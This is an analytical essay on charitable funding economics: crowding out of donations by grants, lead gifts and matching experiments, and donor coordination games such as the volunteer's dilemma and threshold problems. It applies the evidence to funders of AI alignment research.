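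IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, a review for policymakers, concludes that there is little evidence of crowding out. The 6-cent average seems to support this, but any study in it that does not account for factors that affect both grants and donations will be biased towards finding crowding in. Correcting for these factors moved Andreoni and Payne's estimate from a gain of 2.5 cents to a loss of 76, and an earlier estimate by Payne from about zero to a loss of around 50. Crowding out for an average charity is probably some way above zero, although the size of the correction depends on finding a good substitute for a random grant, and political seniority is not an ideal one.

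The laboratory's 64 cents and the American charities' 76 cents measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. The laboratory figure measures how donors react when they know exactly what someone else has given and no charity is asking them for money. The American figure comes almost entirely from charities fundraising less after receiving a grant, and their donors may not know about the grant at all. Both effects could occur together where donors are well informed and grantees also reduce their fundraising.

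### Large private gifts

De Wit and colleagues reason that if other donors give less after a foundation's gift, it is because the gift has reduced the need, since those donors did not pay for it through their taxes. They also expect the response to depend on who gave the money. In one experiment, business funding reduced individual donations, perhaps because donors suspected corporate influence, whereas a foundation's support might reassure them. But few studies examine how foundations, businesses and households respond to each other's giving.

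In Canada, Andreoni and Payne found that about a third of the crowding out after a government grant came from other institutions, such as foundations and other charities. One explanation, reported by Andreoni and colleagues, is that the grant did not encourage these institutions to give because they are probably better informed than individual donors and so learn little from a grant about a charity's quality. The Canadian result is a closer parallel to the large alignment funders than anything in the American data, although the money that displaced the institutions' giving was public.

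Among private gifts, the nearest parallel may be MacKenzie Scott's large unrestricted donations, whose recipients the Center for Effective Philanthropy has surveyed. Recipients can report whether their other income rose or fell after a gift, whether they cut their fundraising, and whether any funder said it was leaving because of the gift, but not what they would have raised without it. Major donors often pick organisations that are already growing, so a recipient's other income might have risen anyway. Its director has little way of knowing about donors who heard of the gift and gave elsewhere, and may not want to describe a generous gift as a problem. To measure crowding out, a researcher would also need to follow similar organisations that received nothing, as the lottery study did.

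### When a large funder leaves

If crowding out worked equally in reverse, other donors would replace 76 cents of every dollar that a government withdrew from an American charity. The estimate assumes this symmetry because it treats rises and falls in grants alike. The assumption has some support, as De Wit and colleagues read the American and Canadian studies as showing that charities put more effort into fundraising when their government support falls.

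By contrast, de Wit and colleagues describe a 2019 German study by Schubert and Boenigk, which found that falling government funding started a "starvation cycle" in which organisations had increasing difficulty bringing in income. In a starvation cycle, charities keep their overheads low to please funders and so lack the staff and systems they need to raise money. In his dissertation, *Philanthropy in the welfare state* (2018), Arjen de Wit argues that donations usually cannot make up for government cuts, and that donors' response depends on what they know, their resources and values, and the type of charity.

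These findings are compatible if replacing a lost grant takes time and money. A charity with a working fundraising department can increase its fundraising when a grant ends, but one that let the department go has to rebuild it first. Replacement also depends on how many charities lose funding at once. A charity that loses a single grant can approach donors who have spare money, but when a funder leaves a whole field, all its former grantees approach the same donors in the same months, and one charity's success may come at the expense of the others. An estimate based on single charities would then overstate how much of the lost funding the field can replace.

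### How far the estimates carry over to alignment

For a new project at a small organisation, the lottery study is probably the best guide, and it suggests crowding out near zero. For an established group with several donors, the medium-sized near misses and the American charities suggest between 50 and 75 cents per dollar, much of it within the group's control. For a well-informed donor who cares mainly about results, the most relevant range is the 42 to 64 cents in the Pittsburgh experiment, though those students could only keep the money they did not give, whereas an alignment donor can fund another project instead.

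Alignment's larger funders can see much of what the others have funded and try to direct money to wherever it is most needed, which should raise the rate of crowding out. Other features of the field should lower it, especially the number of new organisations with no other income to lose. All of these studies measure crowding out for single grantees, and none measures how much of the displaced money stays within a field.

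An alignment funder could repeat the British comparison by following both the applicants who narrowly missed its standard and those who narrowly met it, but the result would be rough. Even with more than 3,000 near misses, the lottery study's estimates were too imprecise to show whether a pound granted to a medium-sized charity raised its income over five years by 20p or £2, and alignment funders have far fewer applicants to compare.

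## Do large gifts attract smaller ones?

Professional fundraisers think large gifts attract smaller ones. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni 2006) quotes a standard American handbook that advises charities to secure a lead gift, worth at least 10 per cent of the target, that they can announce before asking anyone else. The standard economic model doesn't support this advice. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund 2002) explains that if donors already know what a project is worth, announcing the first gift doesn't raise the total and can even lower it. A lead gift must therefore do something the model leaves out. It might show other donors that someone has checked the project, or it might bring a fundraising target within reach.

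### Why a lead gift might help

In Vesterlund's model, two donors consider a charity that is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. The first donor can pay to find out which it is. The charity then announces her gift, and the second donor decides how much to add. Each donor's satisfaction is the square root of her own consumption plus, if the charity is valuable, the square root of its total funding.

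Suppose each donor has $100 and the charity is in fact valuable. If neither donor investigates, each gives $11 and the charity gets $22. If both know the charity is valuable, each gives $33 and it gets $67. If only the first donor knows, she gives nearly $43, the second adds nearly $29, and the charity gets a little over $71.

The first donor gives $43 instead of $33 because a smaller gift would not be convincing. A donor who had not investigated might give $33 as a bluff to draw in the second donor's money, but a $43 bluff would cost more than it is worth. The second donor learns about the charity's quality from the announced gift, so she gives far more than the $11 she would have given in ignorance. She still gives less than the $33 she would have given if she had known the quality all along, because the extra $10 in the first gift crowds out some of hers.

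In Andreoni's version, a mediocre project has some value too. The lead donor benefits from whatever the others give, so she has a reason to exaggerate the project's quality, and only an exceptionally large gift is convincing. The richest donor can most easily afford one, so she goes first. If she gives nothing, the others conclude that she looked at the project and found it poor. Andreoni thinks a foundation can play the same role, because it has a limited budget and other uses for the money. *After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) shows that informed donors may go first even when no fundraiser arranges the order, because the uninformed will copy them.

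The explanation based on targets holds even if every donor knows a project's quality. Some projects are useless below a minimum size. If a project needs $3,000 and every donor expects the others to give too little, nobody gives, even though all of them would have given to a campaign that looked likely to succeed. A lead gift reduces the amount still needed and can rule out that outcome. Andreoni proposed this theory in 1998, and a field experiment in Florida tested it soon afterwards.

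### Seed money for a $3,000 computer

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 fairly prosperous households on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. Depending on the group, the letter said that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price. The letters to three of the groups promised a refund if the campaign fell short, while the letters to the other three said that the centre would then spend the money on something else.

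| Seed money | Households that gave | Total given, no refund offer | Total given, refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.7% | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 | 6.4% | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | 8.2% | $1,485 | $1,775 |

More seed money brought in more donors, and the average gift more than doubled. Between the lowest and highest levels, an extra $1,700 of seed money raised a group's donations by about $1,340, a crowding-out rate of roughly minus 80 cents per dollar. That rate applies only to a mailing of 500 letters, since the same seed money would have influenced more people in a larger mailing. Every group had some seed money, so the experiment had no comparison with none. List and Lucking-Reiley expect the effect to reverse as the lead gift approaches the full price of the project.

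The refund helps separate the two explanations. If seed money worked by removing donors' fear of contributing to a campaign that fails, it should have made little difference to the groups with refunds, who would get their money back anyway. It made about as much difference to them as to the others. Donations also rose gradually with seed money, whereas the target theory predicts a jump from nothing to the full price. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore consider the signal of quality a promising alternative, although households may also have treated the seed money as a hint about how much to give.

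### What a match adds

A match is a donor's promise to add a set amount for each dollar that others give. Unlike an outright lead gift, it makes giving cheaper for those others. With a one-to-one match, another donor can provide $100 of funding for $50.

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching offers on 50,083 past supporters of an American civil liberties group. A third received an ordinary appeal. The rest learned that a fellow member would add one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. The last column below shows the increase in donations over the ordinary appeal, divided by the matching money.

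| Match per dollar given | Donations per letter | Donations plus match, per letter | Extra donations per matching dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.81 | $0.81 | |
| $1 | $0.94 | $1.87 | 13 cents |
| $2 | $1.03 | $3.08 | 10 cents |
| $3 | $0.94 | $3.75 | 4 cents |

Total receipts more than quadrupled under the most generous match, but nearly all of the increase was the matching donor's own money. The other donors gave 19 per cent more under the three matches combined, and higher match ratios did not increase their giving further. The increase in the share of recipients who gave, from 1.8 per cent without a match to 2.2 per cent with one, is well established. The increase in the amount given is borderline statistically significant, and almost all of it came from states that had voted for George W. Bush.

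The experiment also combines two changes, announcing a large donor and offering a match, because the ordinary appeal did not mention a large donor. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated them with 14,000 letters asking people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera to give to a youth project. Some letters did not mention a lead donor, some announced an outright gift of €60,000, and some said the donor would give up to €60,000 by adding 50 cents or one euro to each euro received.

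| Letter | Average gift | Average gift plus match |
|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | €74 | €74 |
| Lead gift of €60,000 | €132 | €132 |
| Match of 50 cents per euro | €101 | €151 |
| Match of one euro per euro | €92 | €185 |

Mentioning the lead gift raised the average donation by more than three-quarters. Using the gift to match donations instead reduced what people paid, but increased what the project received per donor, including the match.

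A match lowers the price of giving, so donors can be expected to give less of their own money. Consider someone who would have given €132 after reading about the lead gift. If she wants the project to receive €132, a full match lets her achieve that with €66. If she cares only about how much she gives herself, she still gives €132 and the project gets €264. The average donor offered the match gave €92, which is between the two. The match added €92 per donor, but donors gave €40 less, so the project gained about €53. Each matching euro therefore displaced about 43 cents of donors' own giving. The match letters also had a slightly higher response rate, 4.2 per cent against 3.5. If that difference is not due to chance, the displacement measured over all the letters sent is only about 19 cents per matching euro.

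The Munich and American results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. A match increases giving in both compared with a letter that mentions no large donor, but reduces giving compared with a letter that simply announces the large donor's gift. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity should announce the gift without offering a match if it can, but should accept a match if the lead donor will not give otherwise. In that case, Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2013), in *Comparing charitable fundraising schemes*, recommend a more complicated match. One version adds money only to gifts above a threshold, so that a donor cannot gain from the match by giving less.

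This advice may not hold for poorer donors. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Steffen Huck's website, reports that matching raised total giving by 37 per cent in an experiment on 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan. It attributes the result to poor donors' greater sensitivity to price. Neither the Kyrgyz donors nor the opera's audience resemble a wealthy alignment funder, but the opera's audience is closer.

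### Does the lead donor's name matter?

If lead gifts work as a signal, a gift from a donor known for careful research should attract more money than one from a stranger. Karlan and List (2012) tested this in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, using letters for an international development charity. All the letters in the relevant comparison offered a match, but only some named the Gates Foundation as its source. In the 2012 version of the study, naming the foundation raised income per letter from new donors by 51 per cent, or about 12 cents. The effect was strongest among people who had given to other poverty charities that the foundation supported.

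Both letters offered the same match, so the match rate cannot explain the difference. The pattern among previous donors suggests that the foundation's judgement mattered most to people who already shared its interests. Karlan and List think a signal of quality is the most likely explanation but do not rule out others. A famous name might also get more people to read the letter.

The only one of these experiments on rich donors is much harder to interpret. For *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, Levin, Levitt and List (2016) sent appeals to 5,675 people on the University of Chicago business school's donor list. The school estimated that half of them could afford to give more than $25,000 a year. Some received a match offer that lasted until the end of 2009, and others a signed book, an invitation to a talk, or both. Over the next three and a half years, those who had received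 any of these gave over $8,000 more each than those who received only a letter, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

However, one person's $10 million gift accounts for about half of the increase, and it arrived after the match had expired. When the researchers capped each person's giving at $1 million, which affected just 15 people, the estimates fell substantially. They found little extra giving during the weeks the match was available. Levin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the largest gifts fell where they did by luck. A single letter is unlikely to have caused a $10 million donation, so the experiment establishes little about how rich donors respond to a match, except that the match did not produce a rush of large gifts before the deadline.

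### Gifts moved from another month or another charity

Even when the matching money is excluded, donation totals can overstate how much a campaign added. Karlan and List counted gifts made within a month of their letter, but the civil liberties group asks its supporters for money eight to ten times a year. Someone who would have given in October may have given in August instead because of the match. The experiment would then count the August gift as a gain and miss the loss in October.

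The evidence on later giving is mixed. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier in which a match encouraged students in Zurich to donate, but students offered the match gave less in the long run than those who were not. A later draft of the Gates study found that the effects continued after the matching period. The difference may be that donors in the Gates study had learned that the charity was good, while the students were responding to a temporary discount and had a reason to stop when it ended.

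All of these experiments counted only gifts to the charity that sent the letters, so they do not measure how much of the extra money would otherwise have gone to other organisations in the same field.

### When is a match honest?

A charity that offers a match tells donors that their gifts will release someone else's money. If the large donor would have given the full sum anyway, that claim is false. Critics call such a match illusory and object that it gets people to give by misleading them about their influence. Karlan and List acknowledge that people may suspect a marketing trick and ignore the offer, although the matches in their own experiment really did depend on people's gifts.

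Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a match is real. The Kresge Foundation, an American funder, made its grants conditional on the charity raising a stated sum from others. In 2000 it withdrew only 0.62 per cent of the nearly $108 million it had pledged. Kresge said this was because nearly all its grantees met the condition. Andreoni doubts that the threat to withdraw money was credible because, by anecdotal accounts, the foundation did so only after extending deadlines and coaching the charity, and often withdrew only part of the grant.

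Even when a match is conditional, one more donation may not increase what the matching donor gives. Suppose a foundation will match up to $100,000 and other donors are certain to give $150,000. If one of them keeps her $1,000, the foundation still pays the full $100,000. In the wider Munich experiment, the opera raised more than €120,000 from all 25,000 letters, enough to use up the lead donor's entire €60,000.

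One defence of illusory matches is that matching works. Fundraisers told Andreoni's sources that donors are easier to motivate with a match, and Andreoni thinks a match may be effective even when nobody would really withdraw the money. This explains why charities use illusory matches but doesn't answer the complaint, since the donor is still acting on a false belief.

A better defence is that the large donor has other uses for the money. If it would spend unclaimed funds elsewhere, the small donor does influence where they go, but usually by less than the offer implies. Suppose a foundation matches gifts to an alignment project dollar for dollar and would otherwise send the money to another project that it considers 80 per cent as good. By the foundation's valuation, a donor who gives $1 adds $1 of value directly and 20 cents by moving the foundation's dollar, for a total of $1.20 rather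 than the $2 implied by the offer.

Making the match real also has a drawback. If other donors claim only $60,000 of a $100,000 match, the foundation must withhold $40,000 from a project it may consider the best use of the money. If it pays anyway, its next match will be less credible. A donor who intends to pay regardless can avoid this problem by announcing an outright gift, and the Munich results suggest that other donors will then give more as well.

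### Would this work on alignment donors?

Most people in these experiments gave small sums in response to a letter, and probably few had studied the charity closely. Alignment's larger funders are much better informed, so they may learn nothing new from the kind of lead gift that impresses small donors.

The price effect of a match could be strong among alignment donors, but it could mostly move money between projects. A donor who compares projects by results should favour one where her dollar brings in another, provided she believes the promise to match. But if her budget for alignment is fixed, the money comes from her next choice in the same field. A match like the one Open Philanthropy offered two grant funds in 2023 could therefore raise those funds' income without raising the field's.

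A large gift's signal of quality should weaken as donors become better informed, and in Vesterlund's model it disappears when everyone knows what the project is worth. Alignment funders are not that well informed, since investigating a grant takes scarce staff time and even a specialist may know little about a neighbouring subject. But they can learn from each other more easily by asking, and a funder that has shared its reasons honestly over many grants does not need to make an oversized gift to be believed.

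For individual donors without research staff, a lead gift from a known funder is still useful evidence that a project is good. The Gates experiment suggests that it will mainly influence donors who already trust the funder's judgement. Someone who gives to alignment because she thinks Coefficient Giving overlooks good projects has less reason to follow its lead. The absence of a lead gift can also mislead donors. In Andreoni's model, the richest donor stays out only when the project is low quality, but a real funder may stay out because the project is outside its programme or because nobody had time to read the application. If smaller donors take the funder's absence as a bad sign, they will withhold money from some of the projects that most need their support.

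A lead gift can attract other donors by bringing a target within reach. This mechanism received the least support in Florida, but it is the one most likely to work on experts. An expert may be certain that a new research group is worth funding and still hesitate to give $500,000 if the group needs $2 million to open, because she doubts it will raise the other $1.5 million. A firm commitment from a large funder removes that doubt. The Florida experiment was a weak test for this kind of donor, because no household gave more than $250 and the centre had other uses for the money if a campaign failed. The benefit is limited to projects that need a minimum amount of money to go ahead. An established group that wants to hire one more researcher can use most gifts as they arrive, so a lead gift does not make the next donor's money any more useful.

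## Why might several willing donors leave a good project unfunded?

A project can go without money even when several donors would each pay for all of it, because each would rather another donor paid. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, described the problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). In his example, Alice and Bob are both willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob intends to fill it, her best response is to give that charity nothing and perhaps support another. Bob has the same incentive if he learns of Alice's plans. Each therefore has a reason to hide any plan to give and to wait, hoping the other will give first.

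In a real case Karnofsky had in mind, a donor had told GiveWell about a planned gift of $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity. GiveWell wanted the charity to raise $6.3 million in all, and the donor wanted it to have more. If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have steered other money elsewhere and the charity would have raised about $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the season, the charity would have raised about $7.3 million. Telling GiveWell could therefore have cost the charity $1 million, so they agreed a compromise.

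Alice and Bob each have to decide whether to pay and how long to wait. The simplest model leaves out the waiting.

### When one funder is enough

The volunteer's dilemma, named by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, is a game in which one volunteer can provide something that benefits a whole group (Diekmann 1985, *Volunteer's Dilemma*). Suppose *n* funders decide simultaneously, without talking, whether to pay *c* for a project worth *b* to each of them. One payment is enough, and *b* is larger than *c*, so any of them would pay if she were the only funder. A funder who pays gets *b* − *c*. A funder who doesn't pay gets *b* if somebody else pays, and nothing if nobody does.

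For a donor with a fixed budget, *c* is the good her money would have done at her second choice, so *c*/*b* measures how close her second choice comes to her favourite.

The game has *n* equilibria in which exactly one funder pays. In any of these, the project goes ahead without waste, but the game gives the funders no basis for choosing which of them should pay. If they are alike and cannot talk, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each pays with the same probability.

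Let *q* be the probability that any one funder holds back. A funder who holds back loses the project only if all *n* − 1 others do so too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). She leaves her decision to chance only if paying and holding back are worth the same to her:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)).

This gives *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*, and so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Nobody pays if all *n* funders hold back, which has probability *q*^*n*, or

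(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

The table shows the results when the second choice is half as good as the favourite, so that *c*/*b* is 0.5.

| Funders | Chance that each one pays | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 37% | 17% |

A single funder would always pay for the project, but each additional willing funder makes it less likely to be funded. With very many funders, the chance that it goes unfunded approaches *c*/*b*. A project is also more likely to go unfunded when the funders have a better second choice. If the second choice is 80 per cent as good as the favourite, two funders both hold back 64 per cent of the time, although less is lost when they do.

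In this equilibrium each funder expects to end up with *b* − *c*, the same as she would get by always paying. On average she gains nothing from the others' willingness to pay, because failures to fund the project and double payments cancel the benefit. Suppose the project costs $100,000 and is worth $200,000 to each of two funders. Acting separately, each expects a net benefit of $100,000. If they tossed a coin to decide who pays, each would expect $150,000.

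Donors with different second choices may also withhold money from a shared favourite by giving it elsewhere. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors who each give to their own second choice straight away, assuming that the other will then have to fund the favourite, so the favourite gets nothing.

Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, suggested that donors with similar values could do better by pooling what they know. One would fund the favourite and the other would fund whatever they together judged next best. This removes the motive to free-ride, as in the earlier fixed-budget example. They would still have to talk, since even donors who agree about everything can each assume that the other is funding the favourite. But they would have no reason to mislead each other, so one conversation should be enough. Alice and Bob,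 by contrast, want different things for the rest of their money, so each gains by understating their interest in the project.

### When funders can wait

If nobody pays for a project this month, somebody can still pay next month. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies this version of the problem as a war of attrition, a contest in which delay hurts everyone until somebody gives in.

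Suppose there are two funders, and that both the benefit and the cost of the grant count for less the later it comes, shrinking at a rate *r* per year. If Alice pays now, she gets *b* − *c*. If she waits for a short time d*t*, that net benefit shrinks by *r*(*b* − *c*)d*t*. In return, Bob may give in while she waits. If he gives in at a rate λ, the chance that he does so in that time is λd*t*, and she then saves *c*. In the symmetric equilibrium the expected loss and the expected saving are equal, so λ*c* = *r*(*b* − *c*), and

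λ = *r*(*b* − *c*)/*c*.

The same reasoning gives the same rate for Alice. If *b* is twice *c* and *r* is 50 per cent a year, each donor gives in at a rate of 0.5 a year. Either can end the wait, so it ends at a combined rate of one a year, and the mean delay is one year. On average, the project has lost a third of its value by the time the wait ends.

Funders wait longer when a project is less urgent. If *r* is 10 per cent, the mean delay is five years, and this longer wait keeps the average loss at a third. Delay also increases with the number of funders. With *r* back at 50 per cent, the mean delay is 1.6 years for five funders and 1.8 years for ten.

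In this version somebody always pays eventually. But a project may go unfunded if it loses value while the money does not, as when a study of one generation of AI models becomes less useful once the next generation arrives. Alice then loses *rb* by waiting, instead of *r*(*b* − *c*), so each funder gives in at the rate *rb*/*c*, where *b* is the project's current value. With the same starting numbers, each funder's rate starts at one a year, twice as high as before. The rate falls with the project's value, and after about 17 months the project is worth no more than it costs. There is a 14 per cent chance that neither funder has paid by then, and after that neither will.

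These calculations assume that the funders know each other's costs and benefits. Bliss and Nalebuff assumed instead that each person knows only their own cost. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) explains that people with higher costs then wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first. The delay is then of some use, because it reveals who has the lowest cost.

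Bilodeau and Slivinski's own result concerns a group whose members know everything about each other and face an end date, after which the job is no longer worth doing. They find that someone volunteers immediately. If the members are otherwise alike, it is the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. She would still be willing to act near the end date, when everyone else had given up, so the others can safely leave the job to her. She knows this, so she gains nothing by delaying. With no end date, the game has many equilibria, including some in which a particular person volunteers at once, so the one-year delay above is only one possible outcome.

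This result gives donors more reason to hide how much they want a project funded. If everyone knows which funder is keenest, that funder will end up paying, so she has a reason to appear lukewarm. A very large funder with published priorities cannot easily hide its interest.

The waiting game also requires every funder to prefer that someone else pay. A funder who wants to be the project's backer, perhaps to have a say in how it develops, may rush to pay before a rival can. Bilodeau and Slivinski point out that a person might run for head of a university department just to keep someone else out of the job.

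### When one gift is not enough

A project that is useless below a minimum sum often needs several donors. In *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) studied groups in which each person can make a fixed contribution and the project goes ahead only if enough of them contribute.

Suppose a new research group needs $900,000 to open. Three funders can each give $300,000, and each values the group at $500,000. If all three give, each is $200,000 better off. If only one or two give, the group never opens, and those who gave lose $300,000 each. A funder should therefore give only if she thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that both of the others will. If she thinks the other two will decide independently and are equally likely to give, she needs to think each is at least about 77 per cent likely to do so. All three giving is an equilibrium,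 but so is none giving, because a funder who expects the others to hold back would expect to lose her $300,000 by giving.

Each funder would gladly pay her share and fears only that it will be wasted if the others don't give. Free-riding cannot cause this failure, because the group needs all three gifts and so nobody can benefit from it without paying.

The two problems therefore need different solutions. If the research group promises to refund the money if it falls short, a funder risks nothing by giving. The same is true if she makes a pledge that binds her only if the others also give. Neither arrangement would help Alice and Bob, because either gift is enough on its own and neither donor fears wasting it. They need a way to decide who pays, such as taking turns or splitting the cost. News of other donors' plans also has opposite effects in the two cases. Alice drops out if she hears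 that Bob will give, while a funder of the research group joins in if she hears that the other two will.

Many projects combine both problems. Suppose a fourth, identical funder appears, and the research group still needs only three gifts. Each funder now fears wasting her money but also hopes the other three will give so that she doesn't have to. Without refunds, the only equilibrium in which all four behave alike is for none of them to give. With refunds there is another, in which each gives with probability two-thirds and the group opens 59 per cent of the time. Refunds remove the fear of waste but not the temptation to let the others pay. This agrees with Palfrey and Rosenthal's general finding that refunds raise the expected number of contributors when people leave the decision to chance. They also show that, with or without refunds, it is an equilibrium for exactly the necessary number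 of people to contribute.

The budget of an organisation that does not yet exist is a guess. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that if donors do not know the minimum sum a project needs when they give, they often give too little in every equilibrium. Reassuring donors that the others will give may therefore not be enough.

Donors can also find it harder to coordinate when similar projects compete for their money. In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014) gave laboratory participants money to spend on projects that paid out only if total contributions reached a minimum, with no refunds. When participants could choose among four similar projects instead of one, they gave less overall and reached the minimum less often. If one of the four was clearly the best, they gave almost exactly as they did when it was the only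 one. Highlighting a project at random seemed to help somewhat, though most of the differences were not statistically reliable. When one project stood out because it was slightly worse than the rest, participants ignored it and split their money among the better ones, although they would have done better if they had all funded it.

Alignment donors face something like the four-project case when several new groups with similar plans are looking for start-up money. A respected public ranking could then help more groups open, even if the top-ranked group is only a little better than the others, because each donor would expect the other donors to fund that group.

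### Do larger groups fail more often?

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that larger groups fail more often. In most laboratory tests they fail less often, even though each member does less.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of 2 to 12 people, with the cost of volunteering set at a quarter of the benefit. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. *Application*, a book chapter that re-estimates their model, estimates that a given person volunteers 67 per cent of the time in pairs and 20 per cent in groups of 12, compared with equilibrium values of 75 and 12 per cent. In a group of 12, raising each person's chance of volunteering from 12 to 20 per cent would reduce the chance that nobody volunteers from 22 per cent to about 7.

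Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested groups of up to about 100 people. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member paid a cost, which was €5 in some groups and €8 in others. Each person chose only once. Groups of three found a volunteer 67 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher one. All 16 groups with 15 or more members found one, but these groups also wasted a lot of money. In the group of 103, about 22 people paid when only one needed to.

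Giving people time to wait changes their behaviour more than it changes the outcome. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) gave one participant 20 points and took away one point every second until somebody else spent four points to stop the loss. The potential helpers chose in advance how long they would wait.

| Potential helpers | Helpers who chose to act at once | Victims who got help at some point |
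|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 98.2% |

Most of those who no longer acted immediately chose to act later, as a war of attrition predicts. But the model also predicts that victims in larger groups will wait longer and get help less often, and neither happened. Campos-Mercade explains that the model assumes everyone is willing to help, whereas about 30 per cent of these participants never were, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar pattern in a giving experiment, in which individuals gave less when others could also give, but the recipient ended up with more.

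A second paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020), finds that one person is more likely than a group to produce the good outcome if most people are willing to act, and that a group does better if most are not. This matters for alignment because funders disagree so much about what is worth funding. By analogy, an unusual project that nine funders in ten would reject gains from each extra funder who might look at it. The risk of everyone holding back is greatest for a project that almost every funder likes. The rule is only approximate. Groups in the waiting game did better even though three-quarters of the helpers were willing to act alone, probably because helpers could hold back for a while and still act later.

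Some people do not want to leave the job to others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group except one member a $10 bonus, and let the others volunteer to give up $1 or $4 to help that person. Depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid, 15 to 36 per cent volunteered at the first possible instant, which made sense only if they wanted to be the one who helped. A similar share, 15 to 38 per cent, would help only as a last resort. Public recognition raised the share of eager volunteers from 22 to 36 per cent when helping cost $1, but only from 15 to 19 per cent when it cost $4. Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that a minority of eager volunteers is enough to overcome free-riding, unless the task needs widespread participation. A few donors who like to go first may therefore be enough for a project that needs one grant,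 but not for one that needs ten.

Giving clusters near deadlines. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer to invest. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer invested only in the last moments.

These experiments probably overstate the value of large groups for funders. A participant who pays unnecessarily loses only a few euros, and such careless or generous choices often save the group. A foundation that gives $500,000 has usually investigated the project and asked who else is giving, so it will make fewer accidental grants, and its behaviour may be closer to the equilibrium.

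### What each model predicts about real funders

Economists did not develop these models to describe a handful of foundations. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told GiveWell in 2016 he thought nobody had worked out the theory of its particular coordination problem. The models still make different predictions about how funders behave.

| | Volunteer's dilemma | War of attrition | Threshold problem |
|---|---|---|---|
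| Who could fill the gap | Any one funder | Any one funder | Only several together |
| What the project receives | Nothing, one full grant, or more than it needs | A full grant, but late, often just before a deadline | Offers of part of the money if others give the rest |
| How funders discuss their plans | They keep their interest quiet | They keep it quiet and stress their other options | They are open about it and ask who else will give |
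| When another funder announces a firm grant | They drop out | They drop out | They join |
| When another funder publicly refuses | They become more likely to pay | They pay sooner | They drop out |

A funder might announce early that it never supports a certain kind of work, because if other donors believe this, they will stop waiting for its money and pay for the work themselves. A narrow remit can therefore save a funder money, whether or not it reflects the funder's expertise.

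A little evidence suggests that some donors to charities in general may delay their gifts or keep them secret. In a December 2014 follow-up post, GiveWell said that its plan to redirect money away from charities that had reached their targets might lead some donors to give later or stop reporting their gifts, but it expected the effect to be small. One commenter replied that the plan made him more likely to wait until after the giving season, though he did not expect many others to do the same.

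Most of these signs have other possible causes. Grants can be late because a funder has too few staff. That would delay projects with one interested funder about as much as projects with several, whereas a war of attrition delays only projects with several. Gifts that follow an announcement may mean that donors took the first gift as a sign of quality. If so, later gifts should follow announcements for projects of every size and continue after a project has passed its minimum. If donors were only waiting for assurance that others would give too, the effect should appear only in projects that need a minimum and weaken once they reach it.

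Complete failures are the hardest to detect because a project that never starts leaves little behind except a few rejected applications. Funders reject most such projects because they do not think the work is good enough. To show that coordination failed, an investigator would have to establish that at least one funder would have paid if she had known that nobody else would. Lists of grants do not include this information, so the investigator would have to ask the funders, who may not remember or may prefer not to say.

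## How should a large donor and many small ones share a funding gap?

Between 2014 and 2016, GiveWell and Good Ventures tried several ways of sharing the cost of GiveWell's recommended charities with individual donors, and published their reasoning. The charities worked in global health and poverty, so the episode is not evidence of how alignment donors behave. But Good Ventures later became the largest alignment funder, and any donor of that size has to decide how to share funding gaps with smaller donors.

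### Giving first

In 2014 GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give its recommended charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could have waited until individuals had finished giving in December and then topped up each charity to GiveWell's target. GiveWell rejected this because Good Ventures would have offset every individual's gift, making their choice of charity meaningless. Donors would also have had a reason to wait, and might have given less or stopped reporting their gifts. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the giving season began.

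GiveWell also limited what it told donors during the season. It would announce when a charity was sure to receive as much money as it could use well, but it avoided frequent updates because they would have let donors cancel out one another's gifts.

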